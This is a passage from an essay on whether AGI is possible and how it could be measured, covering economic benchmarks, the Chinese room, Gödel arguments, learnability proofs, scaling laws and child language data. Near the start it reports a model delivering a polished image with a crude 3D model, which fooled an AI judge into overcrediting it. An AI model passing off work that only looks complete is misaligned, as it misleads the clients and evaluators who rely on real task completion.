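Defenders of economic tests reply that these tests measure what people care about. In the blog post *Beyond the Turing Test*, amistrongeryet suggests that the important question about AI is no longer whether it can think but whether it can "hold down a job". The answer to that question is more useful than a score on coloured-grid puzzles to someone deciding what to study or a government planning unemployment benefits. It is less useful to someone who wants to understand intelligence, and it leaves out unpaid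 work such as raising one's own children.

Defenders also argue that economic tests are hard to game, because a client who pays for a floor plan wants one that a builder can use. This argument is more convincing for real clients than for benchmarks. On one Remote Labor Index project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but its 3D model was a crude, untextured shape. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice the difference. When the Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge, the judge credited GPT-5.5 with completing 17.9 per cent of projects, while human judges credited it with 6.3 per cent.

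Developers can also train for work benchmarks, as they did for Chollet's puzzles. *AssetForge* (2026) describes a way to generate business tasks for training agents, which are then tested on AutomationBench. It reports no overlap between the training tasks and all 600 public AutomationBench tasks, so the agents had not simply seen the answers. Such training is no more dishonest than training a new employee, but it may raise scores on simulated inboxes and databases more than it helps in an office with ten years of badly labelled files. If firms kept paying for an agent's work after checking it for a year, that would be good evidence that it could do the work, and harder to fake than a benchmark score. However, this evidence would arrive late and would also reflect the agent's price.

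## Whether thinking is computation

The explanatory reading of the computation-plus-data thesis holds that people produce floor plans, jokes and proofs by computing. Economic tests of AGI don't examine how work is produced, and a client who buys a floor plan may not care how the designer produced it.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said when he accepted an honorary degree from the University of Toronto in June 2025 that the brain is a biological computer, and asked why a digital computer couldn't do the same things. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google defends a similar view in his book *What Is Intelligence?* (2025). He thinks that the brain is literally a computer, which evolved to predict, and that living things have computed since life began, because a cell reproduces by copying and carrying out coded instructions.

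Sutskever's version will not persuade anyone who denies that the brain is a computer. A longer argument reaches the same conclusion without assuming it:

1. Human thinking is the activity of the brain, which is a physical system.
2. A computer could simulate that activity closely enough to respond to any situation as a person might.
3. A state is mental because of the role it plays, whatever it is made of.
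4. An accurate simulation would contain states that play the same roles.
5. So a computer running the right program would think.

The first two premises are enough for the possibility reading. If they are true, some computation can match human performance, whether or not it thinks. The explanatory reading requires a premise that is not on the list, that the brain's own activity is a computation. Simulating a brain would not establish this, just as simulating a hurricane does not show that the hurricane is computing.

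| Claim | Possibility reading | Explanatory reading |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking is physical activity in the brain | needed | needed |
| A computer could simulate that activity | needed | follows from the last claim |
| Mental states are defined by their roles | not needed | needed |
| Those roles are steps in a computation | not needed | needed |

Few scientists dispute the first claim, but dualists reject it because they think the mind is non-physical. People who believe the body is part of thinking would want the simulation to include a body and its surroundings. This would make the simulation much larger, but it would still be of a physical system.

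### Can a computer simulate a brain?

Writers often support the second premise by citing the Church-Turing thesis, named after Turing and the logician Alonzo Church. The thesis is that a Turing machine, Turing's simple mathematical model of a computer, can do any calculation that a person could do by following fixed rules with unlimited paper and time. It is about what people can calculate in this way, not about physics.

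The argument needs a physical version of the thesis, which is that a Turing machine can simulate any physical process as accurately as anyone likes. This version could be false even if the original is true. Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Suppose physicists found a crystal that always answered this correctly, glowing green when given a program that stops and red when given one that doesn't. That would disprove the physical version but not the original, because no clerk could get these answers by following rules.

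Nobody has found such a crystal, and physicists routinely approximate the known laws of nature on computers. An ordinary computer can even simulate a quantum computer, though very slowly. A brain is sensitive to tiny disturbances, so a simulation of a particular woman would soon diverge from her, just as her own thoughts would have been different if she had slept ten minutes longer. But the premise requires only that the simulation respond as a person might, which is much easier than predicting what one person will do.

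The physical thesis sets no limit on how long a simulation can take. One that took a billion years to produce a sentence would satisfy the thesis but would be useless to an engineer. The possibility reading can therefore be true even if nobody ever builds the machine.

### Mental states as roles

The third premise is functionalism, which the philosopher Hilary Putnam developed in the 1960s. On this view, pain is the state that injury usually causes and that makes someone wince, want relief and avoid whatever caused the injury. An octopus has a very different nervous system from a person's, but it can be in pain if it has a state with that role. Philosophers call this multiple realisability, because different materials can realise the same mental state.

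Computation has the same feature. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues point out in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024) that many procedures can sort a list, and that a brain, a computer, a set of water pipes or a group of people could carry out each one.

Multiple realisability makes thinking machines more plausible but the explanatory reading harder to prove. If many mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, a machine that behaves like a person may work quite differently. In *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, van Rooij and Guest compare such a machine to a tide table. Sailors could predict high water from tables long before anyone knew the moon's gravity caused it, but the tables did not explain the tides. Matching a model's internal activity to brain scans does not show that the two work the same way either. The parts of a digital clock and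 a mechanical clock also change together, because both keep time, even though their mechanisms differ.

### Replacing neurons one at a time

Several philosophers have defended functionalism with a thought experiment. Surgeons replace one of a patient's neurons with a chip that responds to every incoming signal exactly as the neuron did. The other neurons receive the same signals as before, so the patient's behaviour does not change. The surgeons then replace the rest one by one, until all 86 billion are chips. The patient still tells the same stories and reacts to people in the same way.

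If the patient no longer has a mind, it must have disappeared at some point. It would be strange if it vanished when a single neuron was replaced. The philosopher David Chalmers considered whether experience might instead fade gradually. Halfway through, the patient would see only a faint pink but sincerely insist that the tomato was bright red. The patient would reason normally and still be badly wrong about their own experience. Chalmers found this possible but very implausible, and concluded that the patient's experience would be as vivid at the end as at the start.

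In Searle's version of the operation, the patient goes blind and is horrified to hear their own voice describing the tomato. But the chips do everything the neurons did, including the work of the neurons that would have produced a cry for help. The patient would have to feel horror without any change in the brain's activity, which is hard to accept for anyone who thinks horror is brain activity.

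A better objection to the chip is that it would have to respond to hormones, change its connections and exchange chemicals with surrounding cells, as neurons do. It might end up much more like a cell than a computer chip. Even if the operation succeeded, it would show only that the brain's organisation matters more than its material. A computer could reproduce that organisation only if it could calculate what each neuron does, so the argument still depends on the second premise.

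### Simulated storms and simulated sums

Searle also pointed out that a computer simulation of a rainstorm leaves nobody wet. Why, then, should a simulation of thinking think?

The usual reply is that some simulations are examples of what they simulate. If someone enters 17 + 25 on a laptop simulating a pocket calculator, the laptop really adds the numbers and gives 42. A simulated chess opponent can really beat someone at chess. The question is whether thinking is more like addition or more like rain, which a simulation doesn't produce.

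Many products of thought are like sums, in that a simulation can produce real ones. A translation made by a simulated translator is a translation, and the computer-generated proofs that Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) describes are proofs. Searle's point therefore does not count against the possibility reading, which concerns only performance. It is a more serious objection to the claim that a simulation would understand or feel. Someone who believes that thought depends on the body's chemistry, or on being alive, will say that simulated thought lacks an essential ingredient, as simulated rain lacks water. A functionalist will answer that the essential ingredient is the functional role, which the simulation reproduces. The comparison with storms illustrates this disagreement but gives neither of them a reason to change their mind.

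### The Chinese room

Searle's more famous argument tries to show that running a program is never enough for understanding. He imagines himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rule book in English. He knows no Chinese. People outside send in questions written in Chinese, and he looks up the characters by their shapes and sends back the ones the rules specify. The rules are so good that his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's.

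Searle is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, yet he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. He concludes that a computer wouldn't understand it either, since it has nothing he lacks. A program only manipulates symbols by their shape, and no amount of this will give them meaning.

Defenders of machine understanding answer that the whole system, including the rules and the stored information, understands Chinese. Searle is only the processor, and nobody claims that a processor understands Chinese by itself. Searle replied that he could memorise the rule book and work outdoors, so that the whole system would be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

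But this does not follow so easily. Suppose someone asks the outdoor Searle in English whether he has been to Shanghai, and he says no. They then ask him in Chinese, and he follows the memorised rules and fondly describes a childhood there, without knowing what he has written. The two sets of answers draw on different information and express different opinions. It is at least reasonable to say that his brain now supports two minds, and that asking one of them cannot show what the other understands. A computer can likewise run a second, simulated computer whose files its own programs cannot read.

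The scale of the task also makes intuition unreliable. A language model with 100 billion adjustable numbers does roughly 200 billion additions and multiplications to produce one piece of a word. At one operation per second, Searle would need more than 6,000 years for each piece. "A man shuffling paper" is therefore a misleading picture of the system, though his slowness does not prove that the system understands.

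A second group of critics agree that a program shut in a room has no understanding, and propose putting it in a robot. With cameras and hands, the program could connect the character for "hamburger" with hamburgers, which is known as grounding. Searle answered that he could sit inside the robot too. The camera would send him more symbols, he would follow more rules, and he wouldn't know that his output moved the robot's arms. He added that these critics had conceded his main point by requiring something besides a program.

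The two replies are stronger together. The man inside the robot doesn't know what the symbols refer to, but neither does a neuron in the visual cortex. If the whole robot can recognise hamburgers, order one and complain that it is burnt, the man's ignorance is weak evidence that the robot understands nothing. Searle's point that the robot reply makes a concession is still fair, because anyone who adopts it can no longer say that understanding is only computation.

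Searle believed that brains produce understanding through their biological powers, and that a machine with equivalent powers could also understand. He did not identify these powers, so nobody can check whether a given machine has them. He also assumed that the program's answers are perfect, so he granted the possibility reading for the sake of argument and objected to the explanatory reading.

### Does a rock run every program?

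The claim that computation explains thinking would be empty if every object carried out every computation. Putnam, who had turned against functionalism by the 1980s, argued that any ordinary object carries out any simple program. Searle similarly thought that the wall behind him must contain some pattern of molecular movements that matched a word-processing program.

Suppose a program goes through the states A, B, A, B. A rock warming in the sun passes through four different physical states, r1, r2, r3 and r4. If we define A as "r1 or r3" and B as "r2 or r4", the rock has also gone through A, B, A, B and so has run the program. The same relabeling would work for a program that describes a human brain for an hour. If this is all it takes to run a program, then either rocks think or running a program has nothing to do with thinking.

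Chalmers replied that a system runs a program only if it goes through the right sequence and would also have responded correctly to other inputs and from other states. A calculator that adds numbers below 1,000 must be able to add any of a million possible pairs. Someone can invent labels afterwards that make a rock's warming match 17 + 25, but those labels don't show what the rock would have done if the input had been 17 + 26.

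This requirement is not quite enough, because Putnam's trick can be extended to cover alternative states too. Chalmers therefore required a program's states to have parts. If a program stores ten digits, the machine needs ten separate physical components, each changing in the right way depending on the others. A calculator has components connected like this, and perhaps a brain does too, but a rock does not.

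The physical facts still do not always determine which single function a device computes, because its states can be labelled in different ways. An electronic gate that gives a high voltage only when both inputs are high computes "and" if high means 1, but "or" if high means 0. This is a much smaller problem than Putnam's, because relabelling cannot turn the gate into a word processor. But it makes "the brain computes" an incomplete hypothesis until someone specifies the components, the states and how they affect one another.

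The possibility reading has nothing to fear from Putnam's rock, which will never answer a question.

### Gödel's theorem and human mathematicians

Searle and Putnam could both allow that a machine might do everything a person does. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that no machine could do this, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). If Lucas and Penrose are right, the possibility reading is false.

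They rely on a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. A formal system is a set of axioms and mechanical rules for deriving theorems, and it is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Gödel showed how to take any such system F that includes basic arithmetic and construct a sentence G that amounts to "F cannot prove this sentence". If F is consistent, it cannot prove G, which makes G true.

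The argument against machines then runs as follows:

1. Suppose that a human mathematician is equivalent to a machine. Then some formal system F proves exactly the statements of arithmetic that the mathematician can prove.
2. By Gödel's theorem, F cannot prove its own sentence G if F is consistent.
3. The mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true.
4. So the mathematician can prove something that F cannot, which contradicts the first step.
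5. The mathematician is therefore not equivalent to any machine.

The mistake is in the third step. Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if* F is consistent, then G is true. F can prove this conditional too, so it gives the mathematician no advantage. To assert G itself, the mathematician must know that F is consistent. Because F supposedly matches everything the mathematician can prove, that means knowing that their own mathematical reasoning is consistent.

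It is not obvious that anyone knows human reasoning is consistent. Gottlob Frege spent years building a logical foundation for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him with a contradiction he had derived from it. Gödel also proved that a consistent formal system with enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. If people are such systems, they should be unable to prove their own consistency, and they appear to be unable to.

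Lucas replied that an inconsistent system can prove anything, including 2 + 2 = 5, whereas people who discover a contradiction correct it. This distinguishes mathematicians from the systems in Gödel's theorem but not from computers, because a programmer can write a program that withdraws earlier conclusions when they conflict. Gödel's theorem does not directly apply to a reasoner that does this.

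In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose tried to repair the argument by supposing that mathematicians know their methods to be sound, meaning that the methods prove only truths. Chalmers responded that a sufficiently capable reasoner who is certain that its own methods are sound can derive a contradiction from that certainty, whether or not it is a machine. The natural conclusion is that nobody can be certain of this.

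Gödel himself concluded more cautiously that either the human mind surpasses every machine or there are mathematical problems that people can never solve. He hoped the first was true but did not claim that his theorem proved it.

Penrose also needed to explain how a physical brain could do something no computer can. He proposed that the brain uses undiscovered, non-computable physics in microtubules, tiny structures inside cells. If true, this would refute the second premise, but there is little evidence for the proposal apart from the argument it is supposed to support.

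### Could anyone learn the right program from data?

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, Iris van Rooij and her colleagues dispute the engineering reading instead. They accept that human cognition is computation and that some program could therefore reproduce it, but they offer a mathematical proof that nobody could find such a program in a realistic time by training on human behaviour.

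They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, with perfect data and free use of every learning method that anyone will ever invent. She can draw as many examples as she has time for, each consisting of a situation and something a person might do in it. She has to find a program, no longer than K bits, whose success rate *p* is slightly better than chance:

$$p \ge \frac{h}{b} + \epsilon(n)$$

- *p* is the probability that the program responds as a person might to a new situation, described by a string of *n* bits.
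- *b* is the number of possible behaviours, and *h* is the number of those that a person might show in that situation.
- The fraction is the chance of choosing a human-like behaviour at random.
- ε(*n*) is a small margin that must not shrink too fast as situations get more complex.

If there are four possible behaviours and people would show only one of them, random choice succeeds 25 per cent of the time, and Ingenia's program has to do slightly better. Her method does not have to find such a program every time, as long as its chance of success is not negligible.

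A problem is tractable if some method solves it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of *n*. For situations of 100 bits, a method that takes *n*³ steps needs a million, which a computer can do in a fraction of a second. A method that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰, more than any computer could finish.

The proof that Ingenia's problem is intractable uses a stranger problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone receives examples that pair a string of bits with a single bit, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either a short, fast program predicts the final bit perfectly, or no program of that length does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The task is to find out which. Results by Hirahara (2022), in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, imply that this is intractable, on an assumption about computing that almost all experts accept. The rest of the proof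 is short:

1. Suppose that Ingenia had a fast method for her problem.
2. Give it the examples from any case of Perfect-vs-Chance, treating the strings as situations and the final bits as behaviours.
3. Run it several times, test each resulting program on new examples, and keep the best one.
4. If that program beats chance, a perfect program exists. If it doesn't, then almost certainly none does.
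5. Ingenia's method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible. So she has no such method.

van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that looks human only in undemanding tests. van Rooij and Guest add that the sun will die out before anyone creates AGI by machine learning.

### The gap between arbitrary data and human data

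In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, published soon after the proof, Guerzhoy (2024) identified a gap in the proof's second step. Ingenia wants a method that works on human behaviour. But in the proof, the method receives examples from any source, including ones unlike anything a person has done. A method could learn human behaviour well and fail on those examples, so the contradiction does not arise.

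Guerzhoy shows that the proof, if it were sound, would also rule out image recognition that has worked since 2012. Nothing in the mathematics refers to people, so "human behaviour" could be replaced by "labels for photographs". The proof would even rule out learning to tell dark images from bright ones. It actually shows only that no fast method can learn from every possible source of data, which computer scientists already believed.

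Human behaviour is highly regular. Chess players follow the rules, and people writing English rarely produce random letters. A learning method can use these regularities, as image-recognition networks do by searching every part of a picture for the same local patterns.

A defender of the proof could reply that human cognition is flexible enough to amount to an arbitrary source, because people can carry out any procedure they are given, including encryption, and a good code is designed to be unlearnable from examples. But people need pen and paper for complicated procedures. If the training data include the written steps, or a program that does the same job, learning may be easy. If the data leave out the secret key, neither a machine nor another person could predict the coded message. Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved human behaviour to be unlearnable. Van Rooij and Guest restate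 the theorem without answering this criticism.

Hirahara and Nanashima have studied what makes a source of data learnable, a question the proof does not address. They describe the sources that a fast algorithm can learn to predict in terms of how well a program can compress the data as it arrives. Nobody has shown mathematically whether human behaviour is such a source. Children provide some evidence that it is, since they come to behave like the people around them in about two decades, though they start with whatever evolution built in.

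The limit on program length creates a second difficulty. In the cases that Hirahara proved hard, a simple kind of rule fits the data, such as "answer 1 if an odd number of the second, fifth and ninth bits are 1". Standard algebra quickly finds a rule that fits, but deciding whether an even shorter program would do is hard. Since a rule of this kind only has to list which of a situation's *n* bits matter, the problem is hard only when the program must be shorter than the description of a single situation, whereas large language models are far longer than the prompts people give them.

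A revised proof could probably avoid this second difficulty by starting from standard assumptions in cryptography, which imply that some sources of data are unlearnable even for much longer programs. It would still have to show that human behaviour is such a source.

Existing machines are relevant too, because the theorem requires only slightly better performance than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues say that today's systems fail to meet even that standard, and that rigorous tests show they behave quite differently from people. The second claim fits Kelly and colleagues' finding that people and models find different things hard. But the best models in that study nearly always gave the answer most people give. The remaining defence is that such questions are too simple to count as situations of human complexity, and the theorem does not specify where that complexity begins.

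### Which assumption the proof needs

The proof's assumption about computing has mattered more since October 2026, when AI refuted a famous hypothesis in the same area. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, as anyone can check a completed sudoku. Some of these problems seem very hard to solve, such as finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another, an example from Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for solving every problem in NP.

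Hirahara proved that a version of Perfect-vs-Chance is NP-hard, using a randomized translation between problems. Ingenia's problem is therefore intractable if no fast method, even one that uses random choices, can solve every problem in NP. This assumption is slightly stronger than the conjecture that P differs from NP, where P is the class of problems that computers can solve quickly without random choices.

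The Exponential Time Hypothesis is a much stronger claim. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each of *n* variables so that a long list of conditions all hold, where each condition involves three variables. The hypothesis was that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed number *c* above zero. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the running time of OpenAI's new algorithm. Apart from a less important factor, it is

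$$2^{O\left(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}\right)}$$

The exponent grows a little more slowly than *n*, which is enough to make the hypothesis false. A fast algorithm would need an exponent that grows no faster than log *n*. The new algorithm's exponent grows much faster than that, so 3-SAT may still have no fast solution, and P versus NP remains open.

The refutation therefore doesn't affect the proof by van Rooij and colleagues, because neither their argument nor Hirahara's theorem assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It also has no practical effect on Ingenia's prospects, because the algorithm tries every possibility on any problem small enough for a computer to store. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that it does so unless the problem has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number about 39,000 digits long.

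Engineers solve many large 3-SAT problems every day with older methods that exploit the structure of practical cases. Lance Fortnow, who writes for Computational Complexity, expects that the new algorithm will never beat these methods, and says he is running out of real-world problems that still need P to equal NP. This supports Guerzhoy's criticism, because an NP-hard problem can be intractable in general but easy in the cases people care about. Even a proof that P does not equal NP would leave open whether human behaviour is one of the easy cases.

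## How much data human learning uses

People who hold the engineering reading expect today's methods to produce AGI once developers supply enough computing power and data. Their best evidence is a set of measurements called scaling laws. The obvious objection is that children learn to talk from far fewer words than any leading language model is trained on.

### Scaling laws

Developers measure how badly a language model predicts text by its loss, which is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that came next. In 2020 the physicist Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, found that loss falls along a smooth curve as developers enlarge the model, its supply of text and its computing power. Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this formula to the results of more than 400 training runs:

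$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{411}{D^{0.28}}$$

- L is the loss.
- N is the number of adjustable numbers in the model.
- D is the amount of training text, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words).
- 1.69 is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because nobody can predict text perfectly.

DeepMind's model Chinchilla had 70 billion adjustable numbers and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94. This corresponds to a perplexity of about 7, meaning that its predictions are as uncertain as a choice among seven equally likely tokens. Each doubling of the text would cut the last term by 18 per cent, so the first doubling would lower it from 0.16 to 0.13. The returns shrink predictably, so a company can train several cheap models, plot the curve, and estimate the loss of a much more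 expensive one before paying for it.

The curve holds only while the method stays the same, and no formula links a given loss to AGI. An employer cannot tell from a fall in loss from 1.94 to 1.91 whether a model can now handle a difficult client. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), now Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. But loss does not reflect the later stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model learns to solve science problems and write code.

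Companies rarely publish their loss figures. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), gives results for 13 of the company's models on a sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. Pachocki argues that most modern AI techniques only harness the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large amount of data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has since fallen by 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

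Raschka (2026) takes these results as support for his title, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, and they do show no plateau. They are weaker evidence that scale alone lowers perplexity, because the graph plots perplexity against the date rather than computing power. Better methods could have caused much of the recent drop.

### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gave the historical argument for scale in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He wrote that researchers repeatedly tried to build human knowledge into their programs, but general methods that could use more computing power worked better in the long run. In chess, programs that used massive search defeated those that relied on human understanding of the game. Two decades later, programs that combined search with learning from self-play did the same in Go. General methods also came to work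 better in speech recognition and computer vision. Sutton called the lesson bitter because many researchers had hoped that their own ideas about thinking would work best.

The history is good evidence about which kinds of method to look for, but weaker evidence that developers have already found the last one they need. No amount of extra computing would have enabled Deep Blue to recognise speech, and each of the successes Sutton describes needed a new method as well as faster chips. The networks that transformed computer vision also depended on their built-in search for local patterns.

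Yann LeCun, the neural network pioneer who thinks human intelligence is specialised, accepts the possibility reading. In LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, he says he has no doubt that machines will one day be as intelligent as people in every domain. He rejects the engineering reading because he thinks this will take "a few conceptual breakthroughs" and not just more scale. He often compares a language model with a small child to argue that scale is not enough.

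### Counting words and counting bytes

*What exactly is Universal Grammar, and has anyone seen it?* estimates how many words a child hears between the ages of one and five. Eight hours a day for four years is 11,680 hours. Children in one study in Manchester heard about 3,600 words an hour, which gives 42 million words. A large language model is trained on about 10 trillion tokens, or roughly 7.5 trillion words, nearly 180,000 times as many as the child hears. LeCun calculated in 2024 that a person reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to read that much.

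The figure for children depends on whether it includes overheard speech. *Infants who are rarely spoken to nevertheless understand many words* (Foushee and Srinivasan, 2024) studied Tseltal infants, whose elders seldom address them. The infants still knew common nouns, and greetings that they could have learned only by overhearing them. Counting only speech directed at children would therefore leave out words that some children learn from. But even if the true figure were ten times higher, the model would still have been trained on 18,000 times as many words.

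LeCun gets a very different result by counting visual input. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds, and that the optic nerve carries 20 megabytes a second. That comes to about 10¹⁵ bytes, compared with 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text for a language model.

He has since changed both figures. Economist Writing Every Day's *Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Notes Limits of Large Language Models* quotes him as saying that the optic nerve carries one megabyte a second and that the training text comes to 10¹⁴ bytes. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports that in 2026 he concluded from such figures that the child and the model have taken in about the same amount of data.

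| What is counted | Child | Language model | Which has more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 42 million | 7.5 trillion | model, by 180,000 times |
| Bytes, with LeCun's figures from 2024 | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 2 × 10¹³ | child, by 58 times |
| Bytes, with LeCun's later figures | 5.8 × 10¹³ | 10¹⁴ | model, by 1.7 times |
| Bytes, counting only what people recognise | 2.9 × 10⁸ | 10¹⁴ | model, by 350,000 times |

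The last row uses a figure from *Vision* (2025). The retina sends the brain about a megabyte a second, but experiments in the 1950s found that people can recognise only about 40 bits of it, enough to encode a short sentence. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) describes a survey by Zheng and Meister of typing, movement, perception and memory, which found that the information that affects how people perform such tasks typically flows at about 10 bits a second.

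Forty bits a second is probably too low a count of a child's data, since the brain may learn from things a person never consciously notices. A megabyte a second is almost certainly too high. At that rate, a child who stares at a wall for a minute receives 60 megabytes but learns next to nothing, because each glimpse is nearly the same as the last. Text usually contains much less repetition. Random static on a television screen would have a very high byte count because nothing in it is predictable, yet there is little in it to learn. LeCun's research aims at systems that discard details they cannot predict, such as the path of every droplet when a bottle of water falls. So on his own theory, a good learner ignores much of what the optic nerve carries.

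Lex Fridman raised a related objection, that people have already compressed a great deal of knowledge into language. LeCun replied that language only approximates mental models and leaves out most of what people know about the physical world. This is a better argument than the byte count because it concerns the kind of information in the data. Blind children receive little or nothing through the optic nerve yet learn to talk and reason, so intelligence cannot depend on having received 10¹⁴ bytes of vision.

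### Training a network on a child's experience

Some researchers have trained neural networks on recordings of what a child saw and heard. Vong and colleagues (2024) used video from a camera worn on one child's head between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The 61 hours of recordings covered about 1 per cent of the child's waking hours and provided 600,000 frames and 37,500 transcribed remarks.

The system has one network that turns each frame into a list of numbers and another that does the same for each remark. Training makes the two lists more alike when the frame and the remark occurred together, and less alike when they did not. If a parent says "get the ball" in the kitchen and later "nice ball" in the garden, the ball is the main thing the scenes share, so training gradually links the ball's appearance to the word.

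In the test, the system had to pick which of four frames matched a word. It was right 61.6 per cent of the time across 22 common categories, against 25 per cent for guessing. CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet, scored 66.7 per cent. The small gap does not show that the system has learned nearly as much as CLIP, because some categories, such as "floor" and "hand", are ambiguous enough in these frames to limit any model's score, and the system did only modestly well on pictures from outside the recordings.

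One child's recordings might have been unusually easy to learn from. *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (Vong and Lake, 2025) used software to transcribe about 500 hours of video from three children, including the original one, and trained separate networks on each child's recordings. On a harder test with 41 categories, the best networks for each child scored 51, 49 and 43 per cent. The lowest scores came from a child whose parents often talked to each other about things that were not in view. Training on about three and a half times as much of the first child's data raised the networks' score on the original test only from 56.9 to 63.2 per cent.

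A fairly generic network can learn what some common nouns refer to from a small part of a child's experience. This is evidence for the possibility reading, but it covers only the easiest part of language. The networks did not have to understand a sentence, follow a story or say anything. They also went through the same recordings up to 100 times, while a child experiences each event only once.

The BabyLM Challenge tests grammar and other language skills at a similar scale. Entrants train models on fewer than 10 million or 100 million words. At the Manchester rate, a child hears 10 million words in about one year and 100 million in about nine and a half years. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) describes two aims for the challenge, to make training cheaper and to study how people learn. A typical grammar question pairs two sentences, such as "the dogs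 bark" and "the dogs barks", and checks whether the model assigns a higher probability to the correct one.

*Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) reports that a masked language model won the 10-million-word track for language tasks in 2025. Such a model learns by filling in blanks anywhere in a passage, using the words on both sides. The winning entry also changed which words it hid as training went on. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a fourth round with a new track for English, Dutch and Chinese.

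These contests limit words but not computing power, and entrants may train a model on the same text ten times. The results show how much engineers can get a model to learn from a small amount of text, which makes them useful evidence about the engineering reading. They are much weaker evidence about children, who hear a sentence once and can't look ahead to the end of it while working out the beginning.

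### What the learner brings

The "no free lunch" theorem implies that every learner needs some built-in preference among the many rules that fit its data. This preference matters more when there is less data. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) points out that when a model is trained on only as much text as a child gets, its results depend mainly on its design, starting values and learning algorithm. A BabyLM model's success is therefore partly due to what its engineers built in.

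Built-in structure can also make up for missing data. *Objects Before Words* (2026) gave a network a bias towards picking out objects before linking them to words. The network then learned more from the same child's recordings that Vong and colleagues had used, and did slightly better on unfamiliar pictures. *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases* (Orhan and Lake, 2024) used 200 hours of one child's video and no special assumptions about vision. Such networks can still develop useful visual representations, so a bias towards objects may help without being essential.

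The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children must have a good deal of structure built in for language. His argument from the poverty of the stimulus is easiest to follow with questions. To turn "the boy is tired" into a question, a child could move the first "is" to the front, or move the "is" that belongs to the main clause. Both rules give "is the boy tired?" But from "the boy who is eating is tired", the first rule produces "is the boy who eating is tired?", which no English speaker says. The argument then runs as follows:

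1. Most questions that children hear fit both rules.
2. Children seldom hear the longer questions that would show which rule is right.
3. Children nevertheless use the right rule.
4. So they must already favour it for some reason other than the data.

*What exactly is Universal Grammar, and has anyone seen it?* objects that 42 million words is a vast amount of evidence. That answers the claim that children learn from almost nothing, but not the second step, since most of those words could be uninformative about this particular choice. Large language models form such questions correctly without anyone programming grammar into them, which shows that a general learner can get the rule from text, but they had trillions of words to learn from. In 2023, Aditya Yedetore and colleagues trained networks only on transcripts of speech to children, and the networks leaned towards the wrong rule.

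If the steps are right, children bring something to the task that those networks lacked. This could be the innate grammar Chomsky believed in, but a general tendency to group things into nested units would also favour the right rule, and knowing what the speaker means might too. A family cat can spend years in the same rooms as a child and hear much of the same speech, but it never learns to talk, so the difference must lie in the learner.

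### Was evolution a training run?

A common reply is that children seem to learn from little data only because evolution did most of the training before they were born. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* applies similar reasoning to a single lifetime. LeCun often points out that a 17-year-old learns to drive in about 20 hours, far less practice than self-driving cars need. But the teenager has already spent years learning how objects move and what other people are likely to do, so the lessons only fine-tune an experienced learner. This version of the reply is convincing because we can observe when and how the earlier learning took place.

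Evolution is a less straightforward case, because it has to pass on its results through the genome. Human DNA has about 3.1 billion letters. Each is one of four kinds and so stores two bits, which makes 6.2 billion bits in total, or about 775 megabytes. A language model with 100 billion adjustable numbers of two bytes each takes up 200 gigabytes, more than 250 times as much. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, so even if every letter of DNA described the brain, there would be less than one ten-thousandth of a bit per connection.

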